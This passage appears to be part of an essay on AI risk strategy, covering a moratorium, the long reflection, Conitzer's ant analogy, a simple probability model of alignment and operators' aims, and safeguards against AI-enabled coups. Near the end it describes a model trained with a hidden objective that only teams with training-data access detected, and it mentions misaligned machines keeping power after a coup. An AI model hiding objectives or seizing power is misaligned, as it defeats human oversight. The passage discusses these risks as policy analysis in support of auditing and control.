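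Another problem with the last step is that a moratorium is itself a moral choice with enormous stakes. Bostrom would point to the people who die while they wait for cures. If ignorance of ethics ruled out every such choice, it would rule out the moratorium too. The best reply is that governments can lift a ban later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction or, perhaps, overthrow a tyrant who has a loyal robot army.

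Philosophers have been trying to solve ethics for about 2,500 years, so a ban on powerful AI that lasted until they succeeded might never end. Conditions that someone could check would be more practical, such as reliable tests for hidden loyalties and a legal limit on how much military AI one person commands.

Governments would also have to enforce the ban, and the calls to slow AI in 2026 showed how reluctant each party is to stop alone. MacAskill favours slowing down but thinks rules on AI research would probably need an international agreement that is very difficult to verify. Limits on new chips or power stations look easier to verify, because inspectors can see a power station. He suggests the United States could pledge to cap the generating capacity it builds each year, and China might then do the same.

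A pause in developing powerful AI would give people time, but it would not in itself make them more moral. Teaching ethics in schools could take 15 to 40 years to affect a large share of adults, so a ten-year ban would help technical research and lawmaking more than it would improve public morals.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more ambitious proposal in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then spend as long as necessary working out what kind of future to aim for. He calls this second stage the long reflection. MacAskill discussed the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People would go on with ordinary life during this period but put off irreversible decisions.

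The reason for patience is that one generation's values might become permanent. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord observes that if humanity's values may become locked in at some point, improving them before then could give people better guidance for millions of years. A loyal AI workforce, for example, could lock in a ruler's values by continuing to enforce his wishes after his death.

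The main objection is that the long reflection may never begin, or may not last. One country that broke the agreement could settle the question for everybody. If the chance of a breach were 2% each year, the agreement would have about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of surviving 50 years and about a 13% chance of surviving a century. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, the chance of lasting 50 years would be about 95%. But reducing the risk that far might take a world authority with great powers of surveillance, which could itself impose its values permanently.

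Reflection might also fail to produce agreement. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange, and they might not want to act on it. They compare persuading people of it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If there are no such truths, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences are happiest.

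These are good reasons not to expect a final answer, but reflection could still be useful without one. People who will never agree about the ideal society might agree that slavery is wrong. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can guide itself toward very good outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Humanity could move toward this gradually, whereas a worldwide halt fails if one powerful country refuses.

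### What ants could ask of people

The long reflection assumes that people could choose good aims if they thought for long enough. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that people could choose good aims for a machine as far above them as they are above ants. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and describes the results in seven short memoirs by the humans.

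In the first memoir, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants, because ants understand predators and bridges. They never study disease, so when a disease strikes, they watch the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release anteaters beside the ants so that there are always some to kill there. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

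Tighter rules prevent the farms but make the humans less useful. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. If they may only take actions that ants recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug. In another memoir, the humans treat the anthill as sacred. They fill Mars with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, and the ants never get the chance to live anywhere else.

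In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that understood such a journey would be very different creatures.

Kinder ants would have done no better, since an ant that cared equally about every colony would still not know what a fungus was. If the analogy holds, making people more compassionate would do little to help them instruct a superintelligence, because they would still lack the necessary understanding.

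The analogy is stronger against detailed instructions than against general ones. A patient who has never heard of enzymes can ask a doctor to cure her and say afterwards whether she feels better. People could likewise give a machine a broad aim and keep the power to revise it, which would help as long as they could tell that something had gone wrong. Their morals would matter here, because a humbler person is more likely to admit that her instructions may be mistaken and to let others change them.

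Conitzer also accepts that many researchers may have less capable machines in mind. A system might surpass people only in speed or engineering, or reach conclusions that people could follow with great effort. His ant analogy is not an argument against trying to align such machines.

Conitzer suggests that for a true superintelligence, the problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that solving it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He takes the term from computer science, where researchers know of no fast way to find perfect solutions to certain problems, such as planning the shortest route for a delivery van with hundreds of stops. They can still find routes that are good enough, and Conitzer hopes for a good enough solution here too.

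If there are objective moral truths, people might let the machine choose what to aim for, provided it cared about those truths. But Conitzer asks whether they would accept its answer if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out and filling the universe with lizards. They might also ignore advice that was merely inconvenient. *The case for trying to make good futures better* doubts that the world would listen if a superintelligence said eating meat was terribly wrong, and adds that people may make irreversible choices before any machine can give such advice.

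### A model with two chances of failure

Let *a* be the chance that powerful AI does what its operators intend, and *m* the chance that the operators' aims are good enough. If the two are independent, the chance of success is *a* × *m*. The numbers below are invented.

| Change | *a* | *m* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Raise *a* by 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Raise *m* by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

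Raising *a* helps slightly more because it is the lower of the two. Each extra point of *a* adds *m* points of success, so making machines obedient would achieve little if their operators' aims were almost certain to be bad.

Cost can matter more than this small difference. Suppose a grant could raise *a* by 0.1, which adds 0.06 to the chance of success. The same money would have to raise *m* by 0.12 to have the same effect. If it could raise *m* by only 0.02, because nobody knows how to improve people's aims reliably, the grant would add just 0.01.

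Work that finishes after powerful AI arrives adds nothing. Suppose alignment research to raise *a* by 0.1 has a 60% chance of finishing in time, and a moral programme to raise *m* by 0.1 has a 20% chance. Their expected gains are 0.036 and 0.010. A moratorium that increased those chances to 90% and 50% would raise the gains to 0.054 and 0.025. Alignment research would still have the larger expected gain, but the moral programme would benefit proportionally more from the extra time.

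The two factors probably also affect each other. More conscientious leaders would spend more on safety, so raising *m* by 0.1 might also raise *a*. If *a* rose by only 0.02, the chance of success would be 0.52 × 0.7 = 0.364, slightly better than from raising *a* alone. But obedient machines might tempt ruthless people to compete harder for control of them. If raising *a* by 0.1 lowered *m* by 0.02, the chance of success would rise only to 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.348. Bad aims could also make machines harder to control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the machines with power, which makes it easy for misaligned ones to keep it.

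Forethought's *Supplement*, which accompanies MacAskill's essays, uses a similar model. Its two factors are the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and how good the future would then be compared with the best that is feasible. If the first is 80% and the second is 10%, raising the second by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising the first by one. This result differs from the example above because the standard is stricter. If "good enough" in that example meant close to the best possible future, *m* might be 0.1. Raising *m* by 0.1 would then double the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10, while raising *a* by 0.1 would increase it only to 0.06.

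Forethought estimates that work to improve the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. It acknowledges that if the case for such work fails, the most likely reason is low tractability. Much of this work concerns the governance of AI and space, so the estimates do not show that moral enhancement in particular would be a good use of money.

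The *a* × *m* model also treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose success is worth 100, a machine that ignores its operators leads to an outcome worth 0, and a machine that faithfully serves bad aims leads to one worth −*V*. The expected value is

100*am* − *Va*(1 − *m*).

Starting from *a* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.6, raising machine obedience (*a*) by 0.1 adds 6 − 0.04*V*, and improving the operators' aims (*m*) by 0.1 adds 5 + 0.05*V*. Improving the operators' aims is therefore the better choice once *V* is above about 11. If *V* is above 150, making machines more obedient does harm on average, because a permanent tyranny with perfectly obedient machines would be so much worse than the other failure.

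This result depends on which failure is worse. Someone who thinks life under a tyrant would be better than extinction might value the tyranny at 20, which makes *V* −20. Raising *a* would then add 6.8, and raising *m* only 4. Few people could give *V* an exact figure, but they should at least decide whether they fear obedient machines controlled by bad people more than machines that nobody controls.

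### Improving the conduct of a few people

If *m* depends on the operators' aims, raising it might not require changing billions of people. MacAskill thinks that if AI improved itself very quickly, whoever controlled the leading project might end up acting as a world government. Most of the world's voters would have little direct influence over the project's decisions, at least at first, so what would matter most is how perhaps a few hundred executives, board members and officials behaved.

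Russell imagined an injection that would make the world's rulers kind, but no such injection exists. Companies and governments can choose their leaders more carefully, though a candidate who wants too much power has good reason to hide it in an interview. Past conduct is better evidence. Someone who has voluntarily given up power, as George Washington did when he declined to seek a third term, is probably a safer choice, but few candidates have had the opportunity.

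Rules can improve leaders' conduct even if their characters stay the same. Suppose ten people each have access to a system that could carry out a coup, and each has a 5% chance of being willing to use it, independently of the others. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A moral treatment that halved each person's willingness would lower this to 22%. If the system instead required three of them to agree, the chance that at least three were willing would be about 1%.

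That figure is too optimistic if one leader appointed the other nine, since they might all be loyal to him or afraid of him. The approvers should therefore answer to different institutions, such as the company, the courts and the legislature. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy their systems from several independent developers. They expect many of the people who might attempt a coup to be opportunists, who might never try without an easy chance.

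Outside auditors could check for secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. An auditor who sees only the finished model may therefore miss the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators. How much protection this gives will depend on what the evaluators can inspect and whether they can publish their findings.

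These measures could work much faster than enhancing whole populations. Within months, a company could require a second person to approve dangerous uses, and a legislature could pass an audit law in a year or two if it wanted to. Even if powerful AI arrived within five years, there would be time for both. Legislators would need some public spirit to pass the law, but they would also have a selfish reason to do so, because they would lose power in a successful coup.

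This kind of moral improvement should therefore come before anyone gives AI systems control of armies or government departments. It does not require everyone to become kinder first, and waiting for that would leave the few people in charge unsupervised.

But audits and shared control are better at preventing crimes than at producing good aims. Voters who cared little about foreigners could still elect a president who ignored foreigners' interests, and changing those voters' attitudes could take a generation.
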